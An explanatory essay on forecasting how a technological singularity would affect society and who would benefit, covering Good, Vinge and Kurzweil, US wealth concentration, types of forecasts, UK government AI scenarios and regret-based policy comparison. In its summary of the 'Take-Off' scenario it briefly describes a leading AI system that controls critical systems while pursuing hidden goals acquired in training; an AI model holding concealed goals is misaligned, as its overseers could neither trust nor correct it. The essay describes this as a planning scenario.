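# Forecasting how the singularity would affect society and who would benefit

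## What is the singularity, and what would it mean for ordinary people to benefit?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up technological change so much that past experience becomes a poor guide to the future. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed versions of the idea since the 1950s, mostly asking whether and when it will happen. People who try to answer the separate question of who would benefit often talk past each other, because they mean different things by "singularity" and "benefit" and make different kinds of claims about the future.

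### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in the mathematician Stan Ulam's account of a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race" (quoted in Vinge, 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*). Three later writers, including Vinge, developed the versions of the idea that people still debate. Readers tend to confuse these versions, even though the three writers made different claims.

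In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and so on, until human intelligence was soon left far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". His argument leaves out the premise that improvements won't become much harder to make. If each one takes much more effort than the one before, progress will become very slow, even if every machine can improve on the last. Good did guess that engineers could build an ultraintelligent machine for only twice the cost of one with ordinary human intelligence, but he called this "fairly probable" and did not derive it.

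Good also estimated the machine's value, half in jest. Another writer had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. He did not discuss how people would divide a megakeynes among themselves.

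Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, argued that existing ways of predicting the future would fail once any intelligence greater than human arrived. He thought "our models must be discarded" at that point because the new world would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from other animals. His list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first use of the term "singularity" in print to January 1983, and he set out the full case at a NASA symposium ten years later. He considered several routes to superhuman intelligence, including computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Fast progress without superhuman intelligence would not count as a singularity, and Vinge expected it to produce only a glut of riches that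 society never properly absorbed.

Although he is the writer most associated with the limits of foresight, he forecast what would happen to jobs in the years before the singularity. He wrote that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, that truly productive work would belong to an ever smaller elite, and that the old predictions of technological unemployment would come true.

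The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word its most popular meaning in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The definition rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He estimates that the rate of "paradigm shifts", meaning changes in fundamental technical approach, doubles every decade. Ten doublings in a century would multiply the rate by 1,024, so Kurzweil expects roughly a thousand times as much progress in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth. To show that he had not picked his milestones to fit, he plotted fifteen separate lists of key events in the history of life and technology, all of which cluster towards the present. These lists are weaker evidence than they seem, because the people who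 compile them probably remember recent events in more detail than distant ones.

In Kurzweil's account, growth never becomes infinite, so the singularity is not one in the mathematical sense. Only people who have not merged with their technology would experience a rupture. He also thinks we can say meaningful things about life afterwards, whereas Vinge mostly thought it was unpredictable. For example, in the questions and answers for his book, Kurzweil expects tiny intelligent robots to overcome pollution and poverty.

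Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false. AI might improve itself quickly while society still changes slowly, because factories, laws and habits take time to adjust. Superhuman intelligence might come from brain implants, without any machine designing its successor. Technology might accelerate for decades without reaching a point beyond which people can't foresee what happens. These differences matter for who benefits. If Vinge is right, that question may have no answer past a certain point. Kurzweil's version allows an answer, and his is optimistic. In Good's version, the answer depends largely on whether the machine meets his condition of being "docile enough" for people to keep it under control, and then on which people control it. From here on, "singularity" has the broad sense given in the opening sentence, and an intelligence explosion is one proposed route to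 it.

Part of Good's loop already exists. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. They often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They have also solved some long-open problems in mathematics. Over a billion people use AI in some form. How a much faster version of this loop would affect wages and benefits is now a practical question for people working today.

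### Unemployment in 2030, put four ways

All three writers gave dates for their predictions. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Vinge would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil named 2045, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. Good and Vinge both expressed some uncertainty, while Kurzweil's date is stated there without any. The twentieth century ended without Good's machine, but a single miss is weak evidence against him, because a person who says "more probable than not" expects to be wrong fairly often.

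This example uses US unemployment in 2030, and all the numbers are invented. A prediction states that something will happen, such as that unemployment will average more than 10% in 2030. Anyone can check it when the year is over, but it doesn't show how sure the speaker is.

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of a clearly defined event, such as a 15% chance that the official unemployment rate will average more than 10% in 2030. The official rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one, so if a million people give up looking, the rate falls even though nobody has found work. A forecaster worried about AI might do better to forecast the share of adults who have jobs. One outcome can hardly show whether 15% was the right number, but over many such forecasts, events given a 15% chance should happen about 15% of the time.

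A conditional forecast says what follows if something else happens first. Suppose an economist believes that if AI can do most office work more cheaply than staff by the end of 2028, the chance of unemployment above 10% is 40%, and that otherwise it is 4%. To get an overall probability she has to weigh the two cases by how likely each is:

P(high unemployment) = P(cheap AI) × 40% + P(no cheap AI) × 4%

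If she gives cheap AI a 30% chance, the result is about 15%. A colleague who accepts both of her conditional forecasts but gives cheap AI an 80% chance arrives at about 33%. Their overall forecasts differ by about a factor of two even though they agree about how AI would affect jobs. Much public disagreement about AI and work may similarly be about how likely cheap AI is, rather than what it would do to jobs. However, nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met.

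A scenario is a coherent account of one way events could go, and it need not have a probability. In one scenario, banks and insurers in 2027 stop replacing clerks who leave, and by 2029 layoffs have spread to accounting and law. House prices fall in cities full of offices, and Congress extends unemployment benefits. In 2030 unemployment reaches 11% while the economy grows by 6%. Another scenario could begin the same way but end with unemployment at 4%, because firms find new work for the clerks. Planners usually write several scenarios and compare them. A state official could use these two to check whether the state's unemployment insurance fund would last in both, without deciding which is more likely.

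### Who owns the capital

"Ordinary people" here means people whose income comes mainly from wages and public benefits. The definition includes a retired nurse on Social Security but not a landlord. It also includes a surgeon on a large salary, who would also lose most of her income if machines did her job.

Capital income is the dividends, interest, rent and business profits people receive for owning things. The labor share is the part of a country's income paid for work, and the remainder is the capital share. Suppose a country earns $100, of which $60 goes to workers. AI then raises the total to $150, and the labor share drops from 60% to 40%. Workers still receive $60, while owners' income rises from $40 to $90. Owners also become wealthier when stock prices rise, but those gains don't count as national income.

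If ownership were spread evenly, such a shift would matter little, because each household would lose as a worker and gain as an owner. In the United States, ownership is very uneven. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates its distribution every quarter. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's figures for net worth, meaning everything a household owns minus its debts, in the second quarter of 2026. For shares in companies and investment funds, the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) gives the percentage held by the bottom half of households in the first quarter, and a companion Federal Reserve series gives the percentage held by the next 40%. Subtracting both from 100% gives the richest tenth's share.

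| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of net worth | Share of company stock and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth | 68.9% | 87.3% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Bottom half | 2.3% | 1.1% |

At these proportions, when a general rise in share prices adds $100 to household wealth, about $87 goes to the richest tenth and about $1 to the bottom half. The richest 1% alone hold around 51% of stock and funds and 32.5% of net worth, the highest share of net worth since the series began in 1989. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the wealth of the richest 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown 68%.

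The share of stock and funds owned by households just below the richest tenth rose from 17.2% in 1989 to 21.2% in 2002 and has since fallen by almost half. Beren puts the bottom half's share of net worth at 3.5% in 1989 and 4.1% at its peak in 1992. It fell below 1% after the housing crash because these households' wealth is mostly in mortgaged homes.

In the Fed's 2022 survey of household finances, 58% of families owned stock, directly or through retirement accounts and funds, up from 53% in 2019. Holdings are small in the bottom half, for which *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) gives a median of $12,600. Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% in early 2000, according to *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (Axios, 2026), which attributes the record to a rally driven by AI. Most families have therefore gained something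 from the rally, but relatively few have become much richer.

The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the detailed household survey behind these figures takes place only every three years, so the Fed interpolates between surveys and projects beyond the latest one. Small year-to-year changes, such as the rise from 35.1% to 36.5% in the Federal Reserve's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026), may partly reflect this method. The stock column omits shares held in workplace pension plans, which are more widely spread, because the Fed classes them as pension rights. It includes stakes in privately held corporations, so a founder's holding counts before the company lists on an exchange. Net worth excludes the right to future Social Security payments, on which many poorer households depend. Adjusting for all of this would still leave the bottom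 half far from an equal share.

### What would count as a benefit

A hypothetical couple, a bookkeeper and a delivery driver, earn $60,000 a year after tax in 2026. All amounts here are in 2026 dollars, adjusted for inflation. Over the next ten years, AI doubles the country's total income while the number of households stays the same. The couple's wages fall to $40,000, and the government starts paying them a yearly sum. Without AI, their income would have grown by 1.5% a year, to about $69,600. The table compares a payment of $26,000, which brings their income to $66,000, with a payment of $50,000, which brings it to $90,000.

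| Test of benefit | What the couple need in 2036 | With $66,000 | With $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher real income than today | More than $60,000 | Pass | Pass |
| Higher real income than without AI | More than $69,600 | Fail | Pass |
| A steady share of total income | $120,000 | Fail | Fail |
| Security and influence | An income they could replace or defend | Doubtful | Doubtful |

With $66,000, the couple would be better off than in 2026 but poorer than they would have been without AI.

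Comparison with today is the easiest test to measure and to pass, since ordinary growth alone would be enough in most decades. Comparison with a world without AI is closer to what people mean when they ask whether AI helped. But nobody can observe that world, so the answer depends on a forecast of what would have happened without AI, and changing the assumptions can reverse it. If the couple's income would have grown by only 0.5% a year without AI, it would have reached about $63,100, and $66,000 would count as a gain.

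People disagree more about the share test. One fair objection is that a household whose income triples while the country's grows tenfold has little to complain about, and that a smaller share of a much larger total may be the best outcome available. But the supply of some things does not grow with output. Land near a city center is limited and households bid against each other for it, so a couple who fall behind everyone else can be priced out even as their real income rises. How much weight the test deserves depends on how much of what people want is scarce in this way.

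Security is a household's ability to withstand a shock or a change of policy. Many households lack it today. Fed Communities' *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* reports that 4 in 10 US adults with incomes under $50,000 said they could not cover a $100 emergency from savings alone. The invented couple face a new risk, because a later government could end their payment. Their income would then fall back to $40,000, a third below where it started, whichever version of the payment they had.

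Influence is whether they could stop that from happening. Workers can strike, and employers and governments need what they produce, but people who live on a transfer have nothing comparable to withhold. Vinge reports a suggestion from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer need citizens. American retirees, however, already live largely on public money and have defended it well by voting, though in a country where the government still depends on everyone else's taxes and labor.

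## How much about a period of very fast change can be predicted?

Whether the couple in the last example would still receive their payment in 2036 depends on politics ten years ahead, which is hard to forecast even in ordinary times. If Vinge is right, nobody can answer such questions once minds more capable than ours are shaping events. His critics reply that his argument supports a narrower conclusion, and that how predictable something is depends on what kind of thing it is.

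### Vinge's argument

Vinge first met the problem as a writer of fiction. He once proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. His account of this appears in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his NASA paper, made a general argument that runs roughly as follows:

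1. Technology produces minds more capable than human ones.
2. These minds take over the work of invention, including the design of further minds, and do it much faster than people can.
3. The course of events comes to depend on what they devise.
4. People can't foresee what they will devise, because anyone who could would already be as capable as they are.
5. People's models of the world therefore fail.

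Vinge supports the claim about speed by comparing animals, people and machines. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines could run such trials faster still.

The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. Someone who can't predict what an inventor will invent may still know a good deal about the results, for example that the invention will obey the laws of physics or that its owner will try to sell it.

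### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion decades earlier, with an argument that doesn't depend on superhuman minds. He was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will later discover, since that would mean knowing it already. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history (McDonough, 2021, *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*). McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation but could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births.

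Faster discovery would make this problem worse. If AI compressed fifty years of research into five, a forecast that used to stay useful for fifty years might last only five. But ignorance of future discoveries makes only the forecasts that depend on them unreliable. Popper accepted that economists can sometimes make conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

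Popper thought that astronomers' success in predicting eclipses centuries ahead had misled people into expecting similar predictions about society. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, an eclipse forecast combines general laws with a description of where the sun, earth and moon are now. It works because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, whereas human society is neither. Popper also distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which can reverse when the conditions behind them change. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a trend in this sense, so even a long record of acceleration doesn't guarantee that the acceleration will continue.

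Forecasts about society, unlike forecasts of eclipses, can change what they predict. McDonough points out that Marx, by describing the faults of capitalism, gave capitalists a chance to correct them and so avoid the revolution he predicted. A forecast of mass layoffs could likewise prompt Congress to pay for retraining. It could also help cause the layoffs if students stopped training as accountants and firms short of accountants bought AI systems instead. A forecaster can try to allow for these reactions, but people may then react to the revised forecast.

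### The 1998 exchange

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week public discussion followed. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the comments under the same title.

In "Singularity and Predictability", the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people often confuse. These are that technological progress will become extremely fast, that superhuman intelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what follows. He doubted the third claim, even if the other two are true. Anyone who fully believed it, he added, would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. The claim could still be true, but his point exposes a tension in Vinge's essay, where Vinge also writes that we have "the freedom to establish initial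 conditions" and so can make a bad outcome less likely.

Bostrom proposed basing predictions on values. A superintelligence would have great power to shape the world to its goals, and he expected it to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. Someone who knew which values the most influential people would hold at the time could therefore narrow the future to a few possible "tracks". It is uncertain, however, whether builders can reliably avoid that mistake. Predicting what would happen to people who live on wages and benefits would also require knowing who the influential people will be and what they will want for everyone else, both of which are hard to predict.

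Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison between humans facing superhuman minds and goldfish facing humans. He argued that goldfish don't understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can and already have sciences of language, logic and computation that apply to many possible minds. He expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", without any sharp limit.

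Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still intuitively favored the strong claim, but he was prepared to defend a milder one, that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress before it. In *Singularity*, a message to the public discussion, Hanson (1998) said it was hard to object much to the milder claim. They still disagreed about how fast the change would be.

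### Predicting the winner without the moves

A weak chess player can't guess the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, but can be almost certain of losing to him. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) used this example to ask what it means to believe that someone is highly intelligent. The weak player would guess the same move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, so the belief must be about who will win rather than about particular moves.

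Arbital illustrates the point with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Your predictions for any single turn are the same for both programs, but you expect to do much better against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder when RandomBlue makes it, but when Deep Blue makes it, the move is probably good for a reason you missed, and your chances of winning have fallen.

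A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post, objected that coin tosses behave similarly, since nobody can predict each toss but about half of a large number will be heads. But the share of heads is predictable for a different reason, which is that independent errors cancel out. This helps little with a singularity, which would affect most firms and workers at once.

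The chess case answers the strong form of Vinge's argument by showing that step 4 can be true while step 5 is false. But it depends on knowing the stronger player's goal, which the rules of chess fix. In an economy, capable AI systems would work for many owners with conflicting aims, and some systems might have aims that nobody intended. An observer could expect a company with better AI to outcompete its rivals without knowing whether its customers, staff or shareholders would get most of the benefit.

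### Sorting the claims

How likely a claim is to stay true through very fast change depends on its subject. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the assumption that AI becomes much more capable over the next two decades.

| Kind of claim | Example | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | No AI will send a message faster than light | High |
| Direction of change | Machines will do a growing share of office tasks | Fairly high |
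| Total output | Output per person will double by 2040 | Moderate, given assumptions about AI |
| Institutions | Congress will still set federal taxes in 2040 | High for a few years, then falling |
| Dates | AI will be able to do any office job by 2029 | Low |
| Distribution | The bottom half will receive a larger share of income in 2040 | Low, unless policy is assumed |

Physical limits hold however clever the inventor is. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 exchange, noted that some limits on computation would apply to any AI. Forecasting has limits too. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball whose uncertainty in position grows about fivefold with each bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an error the width of an atom into one of a couple of centimeters. A superintelligence would face the same problem, so we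 can't count on better AI to make every forecast possible, and knowing these limits helps very little in predicting wages.

The direction of a change is often predictable when many people have a lasting reason to push for it. Firms save money by automating tasks, so they will probably keep doing it. Vinge made a good forecast of this kind in his 1998 replies, where he said a singularity was probably on the way if the most powerful software came to rely on unpredictable, biological methods instead of conventional engineering. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which developers train on data and whose behavior they can't fully predict. The forecast was right about the software, although that doesn't prove the singularity will follow.

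Dates are harder to predict because they depend on how difficult the remaining problems are, and nobody knows that until someone solves them. Jordan (1963) reports in *Philosophy and Ideology* that the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin thought Marxists could predict the direction of social change but not its timing, because they did not know the speed of social processes. But a forecast with no date is very hard to prove wrong, because its supporters can always say that the event is still to come.

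Ordinary economics can at least identify what a forecaster of total output needs to know, which is whether AI would raise output once or permanently raise its growth rate. Hanson argued in 1998 that smarter or faster minds would raise world output only once, by lowering the cost of some kinds of production. Suppose output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year. After thirty years, it reaches about 291 if AI adds a single 20% gain, but about 574 if AI permanently raises growth to 6%. Early data might not show which is happening, because a 20% gain spread over six years would also raise growth to about 6% during those years.

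Hanson noted that computers had made engineers far more productive without speeding up the improvement of computer chips, because the design problems had also become harder. But those computers were tools for human engineers. AI systems that do research themselves could produce one gain after another, which would look much more like permanently faster growth.

Institutions usually change slowly because many people have to agree to change them. Max More, another participant in the exchange, thought this would slow a superintelligence too, since it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies. Slow change makes forecasts a few years ahead fairly reliable, but a war or a financial crisis can overturn an institution within months. Nielsen, who was otherwise optimistic about prediction, was not sure anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would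 evolve.

### Choices nobody has made yet

Distribution would be hard to forecast even for someone who knew exactly what AI would be able to do. In the previous section's example, a country's income rises from $100 to $150 while workers still receive $60. If the government does nothing, owners keep all of the extra $50. If it taxes that gain at 40% and pays the revenue to workers, they have $80. The technology and total income are the same in both cases, assuming the tax does not reduce output. The outcome depends on a future vote and on earlier decisions about who owns the companies.

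Interests, party programs and past votes give forecasters some guidance about political choices. But forecasts of who will gain and who will lose are unusually likely to provoke a reaction, because people who expect to lose have a reason to organize and those who expect to gain have a reason to resist them. Estimating what a particular tax would do is easier than predicting whether a legislature will pass it.

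### Risk and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). With risk, people can calculate the chances, as with dice, or estimate them from records of many similar cases, as insurers do when they price fire cover. Uncertainty in Knight's sense applies when a situation is too unusual for such records to exist, as with the singularity.

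People can still assign a probability to an uncertain event, and many economists and statisticians think they should, because decisions imply probabilities anyway. But that probability may reflect little knowledge. If a chess program has 20 legal moves, someone who gives each a 5% chance will be right 5% of the time without knowing anything about how to play.

Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the probabilities, the possible outcomes or the right model. The two economists in the previous section disagreed about only one probability, the chance of cheap AI. They would disagree more deeply if one expected AI to create new jobs for people, as earlier machines did, and the other expected machines to do the new jobs too. Averaging their unemployment forecasts would then give a figure that neither believed and that might not fit either future.

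Vinge himself responded by writing scenarios. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) advised computer specialists against relying on any extrapolated trend or "single grand projection". Three of its four scenarios depend on what happens to the exponential growth of computing power, which could collapse, level off, or continue until it led to a singularity. In the fourth, governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere. Vinge conceded that a set of scenarios can't cover every surprise.

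In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never learn to use powerful hardware well. He listed warning signs, including ever more spectacular failures of large software projects and falling demand for better chips. The success of AI since then is strong evidence against that scenario. Vinge still thought a singularity was the most likely future, barring catastrophe, but every long-term future he worked out in the talk lacked one, because he considered long-term thinking impractical, almost by definition, in a future with a singularity.

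## How do scenarios work, and when do they mislead?

Vinge, like military planners in the 1950s, turned to scenarios because he had to think about something that had never happened. Planners have since made the method more systematic, and several institutions now apply it to AI. But psychologists have found that working through scenarios can make people's judgments about the future worse.

### From nuclear war to oil prices

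After the Second World War, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organization set up by the US Air Force, tried to calculate the best way to fight a nuclear war. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) recounts that an early model left out so many important variables that its solution was a fleet of aging bombers that would carry no bombs and serve only to overwhelm Soviet air defenses. Two nuclear powers had never fought each other, so the analysts had no records to correct the model with. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, suggested using invented accounts instead. He wrote detailed descriptions of how a war might start and unfold, and called what planners would gain from them "ersatz experience".

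Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, helped bring scenario planning into business. In the early 1970s, most oil executives expected prices to stay as steady as they had been for two decades. Wack separated events that were already bound to happen from those that were still uncertain. He compared the first kind to heavy rain at the top of the Ganges, which makes a flood downstream certain days before it arrives. Demand for oil was rising, and several of the exporters able to meet it had little need for more revenue, so his team wrote scenarios in which prices jumped. When Arab exporters cut supplies in October 1973 and prices roughly quadrupled, Shell's managers had already considered how to respond. This account is weak evidence that the method works in general, because much of it comes from people who worked on the scenarios, and because businesses remember a famous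 success better than the many exercises that led to nothing.

RAND researchers later used computers to test plans against far more futures than anyone could write up as stories. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert and colleagues, describes an approach that RAND calls robust decision making. Analysts test a proposed policy against thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. They then revise the policy to address it and test again. People who disagree about the future don't have to settle on a forecast first, because they can see from the results which of their disagreements would change the decision. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for drought. Those agencies could use tested models of rivers and reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of an economy in which AI does most of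 the research.

### The UK government's five futures

The Anthropic Institute and the International Monetary Fund have both published scenarios for AI's economic effects. The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, has done the exercise twice and describes its method in unusual detail. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) grew out of work in 2023 for an international summit on AI safety, for which its staff consulted more than 70 experts. The work had four steps:

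1. The staff chose five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that matter a great deal and are hard to foresee. These were how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.
2. For each uncertainty they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
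3. They checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that did not fit together, which left 13.
4. Experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative, and the staff wrote a story for each.

The second step is arithmetic, but the third and fourth depend on judgment. To build the five main scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, narrowed 25 factors to nine, which gives 512 combinations if each factor is a yes or a no. CFG dropped some combinations as inconsistent or implausible. It also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, even though it did not consider these futures unlikely. The number of published scenarios that involve misuse is therefore a poor guide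 to how likely misuse is.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, updates the British set. It has six uncertainties because the staff separated whether AI replaces workers from how widely firms use it. They scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. This allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so the five scenarios are a very small sample. The scores are relative, and even a 1 for capability means AI much better than that of mid-2026.

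| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Adoption | Labor displacement | What happens to workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Losses mostly in junior, routine jobs |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Large layoffs in a few sectors, often followed by lower-paid work |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Stable unemployment and faster wage growth |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Unemployment as high as in a recession |
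| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Higher unemployment still, during a boom |

In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and good data slow AI progress after 2028. AI writes nearly all code, but legal liability and public opposition lead firms to limit what it may do unsupervised, and the economy gains little. Progress is just as slow in Open Frontier, where models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones. Firms adapt these models cheaply and lay off junior staff in technology, finance and professional services. Criminals and hostile states use them too, and attacks generally outpace defenses.

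AI is equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, where it can do most of what a remote worker can. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and scarce computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff sharply, and rising salaries increase spending in sectors such as hospitality and construction. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply AI to most users, and from 2029 most firms automate many of their remote jobs. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. The fall in consumer spending cancels almost all the growth that AI would otherwise have brought, and British tax revenue drops as welfare costs rise.

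In Take-Off, AI systems that improve AI soon outperform experts at virtually all mental work. Unemployment is above recession levels, yet the economy grows as fast as it did after the Second World War. Investment and luxury spending by the rich make up for what workers no longer buy. The leading AI system controls critical systems and has hidden goals that it acquired during training.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful pair for the question of who benefits, because workers do well in one and badly in the other with the same technology. But the staff chose the labor displacement scores at the start, so the pair shows only that both outcomes are coherent, not which is more likely or which cause matters most. CFG left job loss out of its nine main factors because it thought job loss depended largely on how autonomous AI systems became. If that is right, two countries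 with equally autonomous AI should lose similar numbers of jobs, and the British pair exaggerates how much law and custom can affect job loss.

The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios, arguing that gathering data and calculating odds can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. But its key findings include the expectation that a few large companies will continue to dominate the most advanced AI, which implies that the Open Frontier scenario is less likely than not. Nobody can score this judgment because it is expressed in words without a probability.

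The scenarios also leave out anything the UK government might do, because a department that wants to test a new benefit needs a baseline without it. They are therefore a poor guide to what British people would experience. The Government Office for Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Its first set also excluded favorable futures on purpose, so that every scenario would contain problems for policymakers to solve. The staff added Augmented Growth to the 2026 set for balance.

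The Department of Health and Social Care has since tested its plans against the three scenarios with more capable AI, interviewing clinicians, regulators and others about them. It assumed advanced AI would exist and thought the open question was how the UK would use, govern and gain from it. That assumption may prove right. In the two slow scenarios, AI is still poor at producing new insights in 2030, but by late 2026 AI systems had already solved some long-open problems in mathematics. Progress in hospitals could still be slow, though, and a plan to train fewer radiologists would look good in all three of the department's scenarios but bad in Slow Burn, which it left out.

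### Comparing policies by regret

Planners who have no agreed probabilities can still compare policies by how badly each could turn out relative to the alternatives. In this example, a government chooses between three ways to help people who live on wages and benefits. It can fund only retraining, start a permanent payment to every adult, or pass a law that raises income support automatically when unemployment crosses a threshold. The payoffs are invented and measure how much better or worse off these people would be, after costs.

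A policy's regret in a scenario is the best payoff available in that scenario minus the policy's own payoff. With extreme change, the universal payment has the highest payoff, 30, and retraining has a payoff of −40 because there are few jobs to retrain for. The regret of retraining is therefore 30 − (−40) = 70. The table gives each payoff with its regret in brackets.

| Policy | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change | Largest regret |
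|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining only | 10 (0) | 6 (1) | −40 (70) | 70 |
| Permanent universal payment | −10 (20) | 2 (5) | 30 (0) | 20 |
| Support triggered by unemployment | 8 (2) | 7 (0) | 20 (10) | 10 |

Triggered support is the most robust choice because it always performs close to the best policy, although it is the best only when change is substantial.

Now suppose the government's economists give modest change a 90% chance, substantial change 9% and extreme change 1%. The expected value of each policy is its average payoff, weighted by these chances:

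Retraining: 0.90 × 10 + 0.09 × 6 + 0.01 × (−40) = 9.14

Triggered support: 0.90 × 8 + 0.09 × 7 + 0.01 × 20 = 8.03

The universal payment comes out at −8.52. Retraining now looks best because the disaster it leads to is so unlikely. Choosing triggered support would mean paying for insurance against that disaster. If the other two scenarios stay at ten to one relative to each other, triggered support overtakes retraining once the chance of extreme change passes about 2.8%. Few people would claim to know whether the chance of something that has never happened is 1% or 3%, so a policy that does tolerably either way has a strong appeal.

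Comparing regrets still depends on probability, because planners must make a rough judgment about which scenarios are likely enough to include. If they had left out extreme change as too far-fetched, retraining would have had the lowest maximum regret, at 1. If they had added an even more extreme scenario, the universal payment might have had the lowest. Planners who make this judgment openly give others a chance to disagree.

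### Why detailed stories mislead

The first section's story of 11% unemployment in 2030 had five steps, beginning with banks that stop replacing clerks and including a fall in house prices. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Adding a detail often makes a story more believable, even though it can't make it more probable. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group gave a higher probability to a California earthquake that caused a deadly flood than another group gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America, although the second event includes the first.

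One remedy is to break the story into steps and estimate the probability of each, given the steps before it. This also shows which steps the ending depends on. Unemployment could reach 11% without any fall in house prices, for example, so 11% unemployment is more likely than the full scenario that leads to it. Critics of detailed scenarios sometimes forget this and conclude that an outcome is improbable because one story leading to it is.

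Tversky and Derek Koehler found a related bias. They argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Most people judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" to be more likely than "death from an accident", although the two mean the same. Listing the ways something could happen brings to mind causes that a general description leaves out. So a reader who sees four separate routes to mass unemployment will probably consider it more likely than a reader who sees only the words "mass unemployment". The longer list sometimes corrects an oversight, but the comparison is unfair if one outcome gets four vivid routes and its opposite gets a single line.

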